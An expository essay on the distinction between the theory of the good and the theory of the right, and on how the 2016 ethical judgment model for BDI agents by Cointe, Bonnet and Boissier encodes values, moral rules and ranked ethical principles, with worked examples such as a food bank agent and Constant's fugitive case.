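# The theory of the good and the theory of the right as separate parts of artificial moral agents

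## The good and the right, and how the distinction reached agent design

Moral philosophers use "good", "bad", "better" and "worse" to assess the value of things such as a pleasure, a life or a state of the world, and they use "right", "wrong", "ought" and "permitted" to assess conduct. A theory of the good, also called a theory of value, is an account of what is valuable or bad. A theory of the right is an account of which actions people ought to do or may do.

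In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) built the distinction between the good and the right into an artificial agent, a program that selects its own actions. One part of the agent holds values and moral rules, and another holds ethical principles and a ranking of them. This division does not exactly match the philosophical distinction, which is much older.

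### The distinction in moral philosophy

In *Value Theory*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes claims about the right, which concern actions, from claims about the good, which concern states of affairs. Claims about the right include that keeping promises is right and lying is wrong. Claims about the good include that pleasure is good and pain is evil, and perhaps that knowledge and virtue are good and vice is evil. A pain can be bad but not wrong, because it is not an action. If someone suffers in an accident that no one could have foreseen, the suffering is bad even though nobody has acted wrongly. A theory of the right therefore covers only what people voluntarily control, while a theory of the good can cover everything that happens.

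Philosophers call claims about good, bad and better *evaluative*, and claims about what is required, permitted or forbidden *deontic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) ranks the relation between the two among the most important questions about value. On teleological views, evaluative facts explain deontic ones, so an act is right because of some good that it brings about or responds to. Other philosophers explain evaluative facts in terms of deontic ones and define the good as what people ought to desire.

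In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that neither the right nor the good can be reduced to the other. For Ross, the moral goodness of an act depends on its motive but its rightness does not, so an act can be right without being morally good. Someone who repays a loan only to impress the neighbours does the right thing, because the debt was due, but there is nothing morally good in the repayment.

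Ross's account of the right is a list of what he called prima facie duties, considerations that always count but that stronger ones can outweigh. People should keep promises, repair the harm they cause, return kindnesses and avoid injuring others. Producing as much good as possible is one duty among several. Ross had no formula for cases where these duties conflict. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross (1877—1971)* recounts, he left them to personal judgment, borrowing Aristotle's phrase "the decision rests with perception". A programmer has to write a procedure for these cases, and much of what agent designers later put under "the right" is an attempt at one.

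Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls the right and the good the two main concepts of ethics, and says that the structure of an ethical theory depends largely on how it defines and connects them. In his view, teleological theories connect them most simply. They first define the good without mentioning the right, and then define the right as whatever maximises the good. Rawls uses "teleological" more narrowly than the encyclopedia, which does not insist on maximising. Rawls thought that much of classical utilitarianism's clarity came from dividing moral judgments into two classes in this way.

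It is also about as close as moral philosophy comes to a specification for a two-part program. One component would assign values to outcomes, and another would apply a rule to those values. But Rawls's independence condition is strict enough to exclude a theory that counts a fair distribution of pleasure among the goods, alongside pleasure itself. Rawls argues that distribution is a matter of right as people ordinarily understand it, so such a theory includes a standard of right in its account of the good and is no longer teleological in the classical sense. A designer who includes "fairness" in an agent's list of values faces the same difficulty.

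### Three families of moral theory

Textbooks usually sort moral theories into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, explains all three with the same scene, in which a woman comes to the aid of an elderly man whom some teenagers are harassing on the subway.

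A consequentialist approves of what the woman did because sparing the man pain and humiliation outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. The classical consequentialist theory of the right is simply that one should always do what will have the best outcome. Nearly everything else depends on the theory of the good. Two people can agree completely about the right and still recommend opposite acts if one holds that only pleasure has value and the other also values knowledge and achievement for their own sake. Rule consequentialists hold instead that people should follow the rules that would maximise well-being, even when following them in a particular case does not. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the consequentialist machines evaluate single acts rather than rules.

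For a deontologist, the woman acted rightly because there is a duty to help people in distress. The good still has a role in such a theory. As Hurka points out, most opponents of consequentialism accept some duty to produce good outcomes, and that duty has no content until someone specifies which outcomes are good. Some of them also base their prohibitions on value. They argue that life is good, so there is a duty to preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it, which is why it would be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. On this view, the good is something to respect as well as bring about. Rawls defines deontological theories broadly, as those that either do not define the good independently of the right or do not define the right as maximising the good. He adds that a theory which ignored consequences altogether would be "irrational, crazy".

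Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. The woman's act was right because it was benevolent and brave, the sort of thing a virtuous person would do. Like consequentialism, virtue ethics puts an evaluative idea first, in this case good character, but the right act expresses the good rather than maximising it. This makes the approach awkward to use in a program that has to approve or reject one action at a time. As Tolmeijer and colleagues note, neither a single act nor a series of acts is enough to show that someone is virtuous, because the reasons behind them matter too, and researchers in machine ethics have seldom used the approach.

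The survey introduces all three families as accounts of when an action is "morally good". In Hurka's vocabulary, they are accounts of when an action is right. The loose usage does little harm in a survey, but it matters when a designer has to decide which claims belong in which part of a program.

Rawls held that in his own theory, justice as fairness, the right is *prior* to the good, a phrase that is easy to misread in a computing context. Utilitarians derive the right from the good. In Rawls's theory, the principles of justice are those that people would agree to in an initial situation of equality, and these principles limit what anyone may do in pursuit of the good. Justice, Rawls writes, does not allow a greater good for many to make up for a loss of freedom for some, and the basic liberties are not open to bargaining.

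"Priority of the right" is thus a claim about justification and authority, not about the order of calculation. The 2016 agent works out which actions are good before it works out which are right, but it makes its final selection using the principles of right, which can permit an action that is bad according to the theory of the good. The order of the steps therefore does not settle whether the right has priority in Rawls's sense.

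### BDI agents and answer set programming

Cointe and colleagues built on a common type of agent, the BDI agent, whose name stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are statements about the situation and other agents, such as "Paul is poor", stored in a database. Its desires are goals, and its intentions are the actions it has selected. These psychological terms are a convention of the field, and the design does not require the program to have an inner life.

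Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015), in *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, place BDI among the architectures for cognitive agents, which reason over a model of the world. Reactive agents have no such model and respond to events with predefined behaviours. Cognitive agents are harder to build and run, because the designer has to supply a correct model and the computation can become heavy. The extra work is probably worthwhile for moral reasoning, since most moral rules mention a circumstance (the recipient is poor, the listener is a liar), and a BDI agent represents its circumstances explicitly, so a rule can refer to them. It also stores its desires separately from its beliefs, so a designer can add a further store for what it holds to be moral.

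To demonstrate their model, Cointe and colleagues used answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, without saying in what order to apply them, and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that are consistent with them. There may be one such set, several or none. Their example is a small world with Robin Hood in it, and these lines come from it:

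```
poor(paul).
-poor(robin_hood).
condition(give,A,B) :- agent(B), agent(A), A!=B, not poor(A).
possibleAction(A,X,B) :- condition(X,A,B).
```

The first line states the fact that Paul is poor. The second uses a minus sign to state explicitly that Robin Hood is not poor. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if". The condition for A to give to B holds if A and B are different agents and the program cannot prove that A is poor. The fourth line makes an action possible for an agent if the action's condition holds. The solver derives that Robin Hood can give to Paul and that Paul cannot give to anyone.

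The word `not` in the third line is weaker than the minus sign, because it means only that the solver cannot derive the statement. If nothing in the program settles whether Marian is poor, the solver concludes that she can give. If the programmer then adds the fact that she is poor, the solver no longer reaches that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Moral rules with exceptions work the same way. For example, "do not lie" may stop applying once it turns out that the person asking is a murderer. Boissier and colleagues had already judged non-monotonic logics, combined with logics of duty and of knowledge, suitable for expressing ethical reasoning.

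### Why designers wanted two parts

The setting was ETHICAA, a project on ethical autonomous agents funded by the French national research agency. The project's 2015 report, partly in French, already separates a theory of *le bon* (the good) from a theory of *le juste* (the right). Calling something good asserts that it has positive value, while calling it right asserts that one must choose it. Boissier and colleagues describe the theory of the good as descriptive and the theory of the right as procedural, since the theory of the right sets out how to use the values or norms. This resembles the contrast in programming between data and the procedure that operates on it, which may be a large part of why the philosophical distinction looked so usable.

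They also had a practical reason for wanting a separate procedure. People build artificial agents to pursue goals for a user or an operator, for instance in trade, transport or defence, and those goals will sometimes conflict with moral duties. They therefore thought that designers could not make an agent whose conduct followed from moral duty alone, but could give an agent an explicit representation of values and an explicit way to arbitrate between those values and its working goals. They found no such arbitration in the usual designs for rule-following agents.

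Cointe and colleagues widened the complaint a year later. They sorted earlier machine ethics into four approaches, each with its own defect.

In "ethics by design", the engineer analyses in advance every situation the agent may meet and programs a safe response to each. One example is an armed drone that follows military rules of engagement. This approach is direct and can be safe, but the finished program contains no general moral concept to inspect, and there is no way to measure how much the ethics of two such agents differ. Casuistry here means inferring rules from a large set of cases that experts have judged. Experts still have to describe many situations, and the resulting behaviour is not guaranteed, because the system may learn too much or too little from its examples. It also reasons by similarity to past cases, whereas the designers wanted deduction from stated premises.

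Logic-based ethics comes closest to what Cointe and colleagues wanted. Researchers had translated a well-known principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the doctrine of double effect (a medieval test for acts with both good and bad effects), into a logic program. Cointe and colleagues grant that this work formalised theories of the right, but they object that it commonly treated the theory of the good as a parameter that the user supplies, and could therefore judge an option by only one principle.

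The "therefore" seems doubtful, because a program that takes its account of the good as a parameter has already separated the good from the right, and nothing stops a programmer from adding further principles. The objection is better read as two complaints. The first is that the good had no internal structure, since nobody had said what values and moral rules consist of or how they bear on an action. The second is that a single principle is not enough for the right, since it may be unable to decide between two options. Cointe and colleagues use the word *dilemma* for cases where a principle fails to indicate the best option under a given theory of the good. They let the agent consult several principles, with a ranking for cases where the principles disagree.

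Cognitive architectures, the fourth approach, represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, sometimes together with heuristics or a model of emotion. These agents could apply norms and justify their decisions, but they could not reason about the ethics of other agents. Making this possible was a central aim of the 2016 model. This partly explains its emphasis on explicit representation, since one agent can reason with another's values only if both have their values written down in a comparable form. Cointe and colleagues also expected that separate, explicit parts would make an agent easier to configure for people who are not specialists in artificial intelligence.

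They took their terms from philosophy, citing Mark Timmons's textbook *Moral Theory: An Introduction* (2012) for the alternative names "theory of values" and "theories of right conduct". A theory of the good consists of moral values and moral rules, which people use to judge behaviour as good or bad. A theory of the right provides criteria for recognising an option as fair, or at least acceptable. In their example, a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is immoral by the theory of the good, but some philosophers would call this theft acceptable under a theory of the right.

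For Hurka, the good concerns states of affairs, and "lying is wrong" is a typical claim about the right. Cointe and colleagues instead attach goodness and badness to actions, so "lying is evil" belongs to their theory of the good. Their theory of the right then reconciles such judgments with what the agent wants and can do. Not all later designs put moral rules in the theory of the good.

### The four steps of the 2016 model

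Cointe and colleagues call the whole procedure an ethical judgment process and write it as a tuple,

$$EJP = \langle AP, EP, GP, RP, O \rangle,$$

whose first four members are an awareness process, an evaluation process, a goodness process and a rightness process. The last member, $O$, is a shared vocabulary: the names of the moral values, such as generosity, and of the labels that a moral rule can attach, such as "moral" and "immoral". The definitions fix what goes into each process and what comes out, and leave the programming open. For simplicity the model judges single actions and not longer plans.

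Awareness turns the state of the world into the agent's current beliefs and desires. In the Robin Hood program, Cointe and colleagues skipped this step and entered the beliefs by hand.

During evaluation, before any moral judgment, the agent tests each action it knows separately for desirability and feasibility. An action is desirable if the agent wants to do it or wants what it would bring about, and feasible if its conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs.

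The Goodness process applies the theory of the good. It computes the set of moral actions from the beliefs, the desires, the list of actions, and the stored values and moral rules. The set can include actions that the agent does not want to do or cannot do, since an act can be moral even if nobody desires it or can carry it out.

Rightness is the step in which the agent tests the desirable, feasible and moral actions against its ethical principles and uses the ranking of those principles to select the rightful action.

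With a few details added, the orphan's case shows how the steps work together. The beliefs are that the shop has apples and that the orphan has no money, and the desire is to eat. Buying an apple and stealing one are both desirable, but only stealing is feasible. Given stored rules that paying is moral and stealing is immoral, the goodness process returns buying, which the orphan cannot do. The outcome then depends on the principles. If the highest-ranked one forbids any immoral act, the orphan goes hungry. If it lets an urgent need prevail when no moral action could meet it, stealing is the rightful action, though the theory of the good still labels it immoral.

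## Values and moral rules as the theory of the good

In the orphan's case, the label "immoral" on stealing came from a rule that the designer had stored. The part of the 2016 model that applies such rules is the goodness process, which Cointe and colleagues define as

$$GP = \langle VS, MR, A_m, ME \rangle.$$

$VS$ is the store of value supports, $MR$ the store of moral rules, $A_m$ the set of moral actions and $ME$ the moral evaluation function, which has the form

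$$ME : 2^{D} \times 2^{B} \times 2^{A} \times 2^{VS} \times 2^{MR} \to 2^{A_m}.$$

$2^X$ is the set of all subsets of $X$. The function takes five sets (desires, beliefs, actions, value supports and moral rules) and returns one set of actions. Cointe and colleagues also specify the form of the stored statements.

### Value supports and moral rules

A value support has the form $\langle\langle a,w\rangle, v\rangle$, where $a$ is an action, $w$ is a set of beliefs and desires that describes a situation, and $v$ is the name of a value. It means that doing $a$ in situation $w$ promotes $v$. The paper has two examples:

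$$\langle\langle give(\alpha), \{belief(poor(\alpha))\}\rangle, generosity\rangle$$

$$\langle\langle tell(\alpha,\varphi), \{belief(\varphi)\}\rangle, honesty\rangle$$

According to the generosity formula, giving to any agent $\alpha$ whom the giver believes to be poor promotes generosity. According to the honesty formula, telling $\alpha$ something the speaker believes to be true promotes honesty.

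One value can have several supports. Honesty might mean never saying what conflicts with one's beliefs, and it might also mean speaking up when someone else believes the opposite, to avoid lying by omission. Cointe and colleagues present their honesty formula as a version of the first meaning, which is not quite accurate. A silent agent meets that requirement, but under the formula an agent is honest only when it speaks. A designer who wants silence to count as honest has to add it to the list of actions and write a support for it.

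A value support only classifies an action and does not call anything good. The evaluation comes from a moral rule, $\langle w, \langle a,v\rangle, m\rangle$, which attaches a moral valuation $m$ to an action or a value in situation $w$. The designer selects the valuations, for instance "moral", "amoral" and "immoral". An underscore marks a slot that the rule leaves open:

$$\langle\{human(\alpha)\}, \langle kill(\alpha), \_\rangle, immoral\rangle$$

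$$\langle\{liar(\alpha)\}, \langle \_, honesty\rangle, quite\ good\rangle$$

The rule that killing a human is immoral applies directly to an action. The rule about honesty with a liar applies to a value, so the agent must first use its value supports to work out which actions count as honest. Two agents can therefore agree on what honesty is and still disagree about whether a liar deserves honesty.

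The boundary between values and moral rules is not firm. In the generosity formula, the recipient's poverty is a condition in the value support. In the Robin Hood program, giving to anyone else is generous, and a moral rule adds that the recipient must be poor. Giving to Paul is approved under both versions. But giving to a rich prince is generous only in the program, so the two versions would give different results if another rule mentioned generosity.

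### Virtue, duty and consequences as kinds of rule

A moral rule with few conditions applies in many situations. For example, "Justice is good" covers any action that promotes justice, while a rule against considering a murderer's religion, skin colour, ethnic origin or political opinions when judging him covers far fewer cases. Cointe and colleagues use this difference in generality to represent the three families of moral theory.

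A virtue approach uses general rules about values, such as "being generous is good". A duty-based approach uses specific rules about actions, such as the requirement in the journalists' code that reporters refuse favoured treatment to advertisers and donors. A consequentialist approach mixes general and specific rules about states and consequences. An example is the article of the French code of medical ethics under which physicians must avoid any act likely to discredit the profession, even outside their work.

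The medical example is weak because the article forbids a class of acts, as a duty does, and only the phrase "likely to discredit" refers to consequences. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, applies the model to trading shares and gives a better example, the rule that investing in a company that will test on animals is not moral. Even so, the format captures only part of consequentialism, because a moral rule labels one action at a time, without comparing the available choices as a consequentialist does.

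In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) describe a second model from the project, which reasons from arguments for and against each plan. They concede that this model also does not clearly express consequentialism, and suggest that a finer scale for effects on a value, from three minuses to three pluses, might help.

The rules also can't fully represent virtue ethics, because they apply to actions and virtue ethics is about the person who acts. They can partly account for the person, since the situation $w$ can include desires as well as beliefs. A designer could write a rule under which a gift is moral only if the giver wants the recipient to be better off, though the examples in the 2016 paper refer only to beliefs.

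### A worked example

The following example is constructed. An agent staffs the desk of a food bank. It believes that Ana is poor, that Ben is waiting, that the delivery van is late and that the storeroom is empty. It has no belief that Ben is poor. Its only desire is to get through the day without complaints. It has two value supports, which are the generosity and honesty formulas above, and two moral rules:

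$$\langle\{\}, \langle \_, generosity\rangle, moral\rangle$$

$$\langle\{waiting(\alpha)\}, \langle \_, honesty\rangle, quite\ good\rangle$$

The empty braces mean that generosity is moral in every situation. The table shows what the agent derives for each of four actions and the results of the separate desirability and feasibility tests.

| Action | Value promoted | Label | Wanted | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
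| Give bread to Ana | generosity | moral | no | no |
| Give bread to Ben | none | none | no | no |
| Tell Ben the van is late | honesty | quite good | no | yes |
| Tell Ben the van is on time | none | none | yes | yes |

If a rating of "quite good" is enough for an action to count as moral, the moral set $A_m$ contains giving bread to Ana and telling Ben that the van is late. The agent wants to do neither, and it cannot give Ana bread because the storeroom is empty. A footnote in the 2016 paper allows for moral actions that are neither desirable nor feasible: $A_m \not\subseteq A_d \cup A_c$, where $A_d$ is the set of desirable actions and $A_c$ the set of feasible ones. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, an extended French version of the model, give the example of "saving the world", which is moral in itself but which an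 agent may be unable to do.

This follows from the inputs to the moral evaluation function, which include the agent's beliefs and desires, which a rule may mention, but not the results of the two tests. Those results should stay out because if the goodness process dropped every action the agent disliked, the agent's morals would depend on its goals, and the rightness process would have no conflict between them left to settle.

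In the example, no rule makes it immoral to tell Ben that the van is on time, even though this is a lie. The act is missing from the moral set for the same reason as giving bread to Ben, which is harmless. A designer can fix this by adding a moral rule against saying what one does not believe, or a negative value support. Cointe and colleagues include such a support in the share-trading version, where buying an asset whose price fluctuates beyond a set limit supports *not*-carefulness.

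The French article makes a related distinction between amoral actions, which are explicitly labelled as morally indifferent, and actions about which there is no moral knowledge. The set $A_m$ cannot represent this distinction because it excludes immoral, amoral and unlabelled actions alike. Many plausible ethical principles depend on whether an action is immoral, so the programs keep the negative labels alongside the set. The formal definition of an ethical principle also includes the moral rules as an input, which would provide the information missing from the set.

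### The loss of degree

Moral valuations can be as fine-grained as the designer likes. The 2016 paper mentions both a simple division into good and evil and a continuous degree of goodness. But the moral evaluation function returns a set of actions, so it must turn each degree of goodness into a decision to include or exclude the action. The 2016 definition gives no rule for doing this.

Boissier and colleagues add in their 2017 report that the moral actions are those that satisfy at least one moral rule. This clarifies the definition a little, but it doesn't specify which labels count as satisfying a rule. Read literally, it also counts an action as moral when one rule labels it moral and five others label it immoral.

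At the food bank, the conversion makes feeding Ana and being frank with Ben equal members of the set, although the rules labelled the first "moral" and the second only "quite good". If the agent had time for only one, the set alone would give it no reason to prefer feeding Ana. The same would hold if one action saved ten lives and the other saved a stranger five minutes. A classical utilitarian needs the theory of the good to measure how much better one outcome is than another, and $A_m$ does not include that information.

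Cointe and colleagues acknowledge the limit. They call their approach qualitative and say that a designer can define several moral valuations, but that the model has no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness. They planned a quantitative extension to measure how far a behaviour is from goodness or rightfulness, partly to compare the ethics of different agents. In the French article of the following year, they acknowledge the limit again and add that they had not tried introducing uncertainty about consequences.

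ETHICAA's *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a later project report, uses numbers for a different purpose. One agent judges another by the weighted share of its observed actions that conform to a set of moral rules. In the implementation, every action has the same weight, and a share from 0.4 up to 0.6 counts as neutral, a range the report calls arbitrary. The share measures how far an agent's record as a whole conforms to the rules, although each action in it still either conforms or does not.

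### When moral rules conflict

According to the French article, an agent needs a further level of reasoning because moral rules can contradict one another. In *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*, a set of slides on the trading application, Cointe (2016) similarly says that values and moral rules are not enough, because an agent may have to choose between options that are both good and bad.

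The trading agents show how easily a conflict arises. Their designers gave them the value "environment" with three subvalues: promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting and fighting climate change. Anything that supports a subvalue also supports the general value. Buying shares in a nuclear power company supports fighting climate change but goes against promoting renewable energy. A moral rule states that acting in line with "environment" is moral. The purchase is therefore both moral and immoral under the same value, and ETHICAA leaves the decision to the theory of the right.

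Cointe and colleagues ran these agents on a simulated market for ten sessions of thirty minutes. The ethical agents never traded shares in EDF, the nuclear producer, while nearly half of their trades were in Legrand, a company with an environmental label. Cointe and colleagues say the agents avoided EDF because of the value supports about nuclear energy. An agent with only the negative support would presumably have behaved the same way, so the support for fighting climate change seems to have had no effect on the outcome.

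The trading program can hold both verdicts because of how it writes them down. It is in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and one of its rules reads:

```
moral_eval(X,V1,moral) :-
    valueSupport(X,V1) & subvalue(V1,"environment").
```

`X` is the action, `V1` is the value concerned, and the last position holds the label. An evaluation with `immoral` as its label is a separate statement and does not contradict this one.

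Cointe and colleagues wrote the 2016 program in answer set programming, with a different encoding. An action counts as moral if a moral rule approves it, and a separate line covers actions that a rule condemns:

```
-moralAction(A,X,B):- -moral(A,A,X,B).
```

The minus signs make an immoral action the strong negation of a moral one. In standard answer set programming, no acceptable set of conclusions can contain both a statement and its strong negation. If one moral rule made an action moral and another made it immoral, the program would have no acceptable set of conclusions, and the agent would get no verdict on any action, even one unrelated to the conflict.

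The published results of the Robin Hood example contain no such clash. But one of the example's ethical principles requires both that an action be moral and that the solver be unable to derive that it is immoral. The second condition is redundant under the standard semantics, because an action that is moral in a consistent set of conclusions cannot also be immoral there. Its presence suggests that Cointe and colleagues expected the two verdicts to occur together. The fault is in the encoding, not the model, and a programmer could fix it by making the label an argument, as the Jason program does.

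A better encoding would reveal the conflict without resolving it. People often resolve such cases by letting a specific rule override a general one, or a more important value override a less important one. The 2016 definitions provide for neither. A moral rule has no field for priority, so a general rule against lying and a specific rule in favour of lying to murderers would both apply to the same lie. The general rule cannot easily include its own exception either, because its situation is a conjunction of beliefs and desires. It can require the belief that the listener is not a murderer, but it cannot express "unless the listener turns out to be one", which non-monotonic logic handles well.

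The argument-based model in the 2017 report handles some conflicts within the theory of the good. It records whether an action promotes a value, betrays it or leaves it unaffected, because avoiding a betrayal is different from promoting a value. A separate list of rules specifies when each value matters. In the report's example, an agent monitors a patient who is endangering his own health and asks the agent not to inform his physician. Honesty always matters to this agent, but privacy matters only when the patient is not endangering his health. Privacy therefore does not matter in this case and cannot conflict with informing the physician. Honesty still matters, and the agent betrays it if it promises to keep the secret and then informs the physician.

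### Where the values come from

None of these definitions specifies which values an agent should have. Boissier and colleagues observe that researchers in artificial intelligence generally treat values as abstract labels and leave the choice to the end user. Their 2017 report therefore turns to the social sciences, where psychologists and political scientists have compiled lists of human values, often from statistical analysis.

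The psychologist Milton Rokeach listed 18 values that describe desirable ends and 18 that describe ways of behaving. Geert Hofstede described national cultures along five dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used two dimensions. The report calls Shalom Schwartz's survey perhaps one of the most complete. Schwartz identified 56 values and grouped them into ten types by the goal they express, such as power, hedonism, benevolence and security. He later refined the ten types into 19. He arranged the types in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

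Schwartz's circle shows which values tend to conflict, but the 2016 model has no way to represent this. Its vocabulary is a flat list of names, and the trading agents add only the relation between a value and its subvalues. The model also has no way to represent priorities among values. According to the research that the report reviews, the values are nearly universal, but people and groups rank them differently and may reorder them from one situation to another. The 2016 agent ranks its ethical principles but not its values.

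Boissier and colleagues also warn that not every value on these lists is moral. Power is one of Schwartz's value types, but few people would call an action moral because it gave the agent control over others. The lists may also omit some moral values, and the surveys differ in their results and biases. An alternative is to draw up values specifically for machines. The report describes Coleman's (2001) list of "artificial virtues", which sorts them into agentive, social, environmental and moral groups. The moral group includes benevolence and impartiality, but also obedience and vulnerability (the capacity to be damaged).

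All these lists name values, but an agent also needs value supports, which connect each value to particular actions in particular situations. For example, someone has to decide that buying shares in a nuclear company counts against renewable energy, and no survey of human values settles that. The designers of the trading agents took the agents' moral values and rules from material that organisations had published online, citing the website of the magazine *Ethical Consumer*. Surveys also record what people value, whereas a philosophical theory of the good is meant to establish what is valuable.

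Boissier and colleagues define moral values, such as justice and equality, as those that concern the conditions of right and wrong conduct, including harms and benefits to others, duties and rights. This definition explains part of the good in terms of the right, so the values would fail Rawls's test of independence even before the agent applied any ethical principle.

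## Ethical principles as tests of right action

Once the goodness process has worked out which actions are moral, the agent tests its options against its ethical principles. In the 2016 model, an ethical principle is a function that represents a philosophical theory and returns a pass or a fail. Cointe and colleagues give Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect as examples of such theories, and they define the function as

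$$p : 2^{A} \times 2^{B} \times 2^{D} \times 2^{MR} \times 2^{V} \to \{\top, \bot\}.$$

The function takes sets of actions, beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, and returns $\top$ for a pass or $\bot$ for a fail. It has no separate input for the action being tested, so the designer presumably has to apply it to one action at a time.

The principles belong to the rightness process,

$$RP = \langle P, \succ_e, A_r, EE, J \rangle.$$

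$P$ is the store of principles, $\succ_e$ is the agent's ranking of them, and $A_r$ is the set of rightful actions. The evaluation function $EE$ applies the principles to the actions and returns a set of triples, each containing an action, a principle and a verdict. These triples form a table with a row for each action and a column for each principle. The judgment function $J$ then uses the ranking to select the rightful action from the table.

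### The fugitive case

Cointe and colleagues fill in such a table for a case that the French politician and author Benjamin Constant used against Kant. In a 1796 pamphlet, Constant objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He wrote that "a German philosopher" considered it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether his intended victim was hiding in our house. According to Wood (2012), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, Constant told the pamphlet's translator, Karl Friedrich Cramer, that he meant Kant.

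In the version for agents, a fugitive hides in agent B's house. A pursuer who wants to kill the fugitive asks B where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B knows the answer and wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Cointe and colleagues say that telling the truth satisfies a moral rule and B's desire, while lying and refusing each satisfy only a moral rule.

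B has three ethical principles. The motivation principle approves any possible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports. The prohibition principle rejects any action that at least one moral rule forbids. The third is the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | Motivation | Prohibition | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
| Lie | pass | fail | fail |
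| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

All three actions pass the motivation test because each is possible and satisfies at least one moral rule. Telling the truth fails the prohibition test because it helps the pursuer commit murder, and lying fails it because B has a rule against lying.

Refusing passes the prohibition test only if B's own murder does not count. The pursuer has threatened to kill B, so refusing could lead to a murder, which the rule on murders is meant to prevent. Cointe and colleagues fixed this in their 2017 French article, where the rule is that endangering *others* is immoral, and B knows that refusing means dying in the fugitive's place. In the French version, lying also satisfies B's desire to avoid trouble, presumably because a pursuer who believes the lie goes away. This version leaves out double effect.

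Refusing passes every test, so B will refuse however it ranks the principles, provided that lower-ranked principles break any ties. The same is true of the French version. Even if B couldn't refuse, the ranking wouldn't matter, because telling the truth and lying both pass motivation, but only telling the truth passes double effect. The example therefore shows how to build the table, but not how the ranking can change what B does.

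Constant's case was harder because silence was not an option. Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) limits the question to cases where a person "cannot avoid answering Yes or No". As Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, the murderer forces the householder to answer by threatening to kill him too. Cointe and colleagues keep the threat but allow refusal, which removes most of the difficulty.

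Without that option, their agent would tell the pursuer where the fugitive is. Kant reached the same conclusion, which Constant thought intolerable, but for a different reason. B would tell the truth because of the verdict on double effect, while Kant argued that a lie weakens trust in statements generally, and with it all rights founded on contract. None of B's principles refers to this loss of trust, and none is a version of the categorical imperative.

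### Does double effect permit telling the truth?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the doctrine, in a discussion of self-defence. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later versions all distinguish causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, which is sometimes permissible, from causing the same harm as a means to that end.

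Cointe and colleagues list four conditions, all of which an action must meet:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, and cannot attain the good effect without the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Their wording mostly follows a 1949 formulation by Joseph Mangan, which the encyclopedia quotes. The requirement that the good effect be impossible to achieve without the bad one resembles a clause in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*.

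Lying fails the first condition of double effect because B has a moral rule against it, which makes a lie bad in itself. But B also has a rule about preventing murders, and telling the truth breaks it, which is why telling the truth failed the prohibition test. If breaking a moral rule is enough to make an action bad in itself, telling the truth fails double effect too. To avoid this result, B would need a way to distinguish the rule against lying, which applies to the act itself, from the rule about preventing murders, which applies to an answer's consequences. The format of a moral rule has no field for this distinction.

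It is also uncertain whether B's act meets the condition on intention. B presumably wants to stay alive and does not want the fugitive dead. However, if B lied and the pursuer believed the lie, it would protect B without leading to the fugitive's death, so B may be able to achieve the good effect without the bad one.

The fugitive's death seems to be a side effect rather than a means to B's safety, because the pursuer spares B in return for an answer and would presumably do so even if the fugitive had already climbed out of a window. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Warren Quinn instead asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose by involving them. B gains safety by revealing the fugitive's hiding place, so telling the truth arguably fails Quinn's test.

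Proportion is the hardest condition to meet. According to the encyclopedia, it usually requires a benefit large enough to offset the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) requires the benefits to outweigh the harm "by a significant amount". Telling the truth would fail this test because it protects B's life by giving up the fugitive's. If an equal benefit were enough, telling the truth could pass, and so could refusing, which risks B's life to protect the fugitive's. But Cointe and colleagues give B only the desire to avoid trouble, which is hardly a grave enough reason to let someone die.

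A reader who makes enough favourable assumptions can reconstruct why telling the truth passes the test of double effect. The agent could not derive this verdict, because the example doesn't give intentions, causal order or the sizes of the effects. Cointe and colleagues stipulate the verdict, writing that functions represent the three principles in abstract form and showing no steps that lead to the verdicts on double effect.

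### What information a principle needs

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of civilians, defenders of the doctrine condemn only the terror bomber. To reproduce that judgment, a program must represent what each bomber intends as well as the explosion and its casualties.

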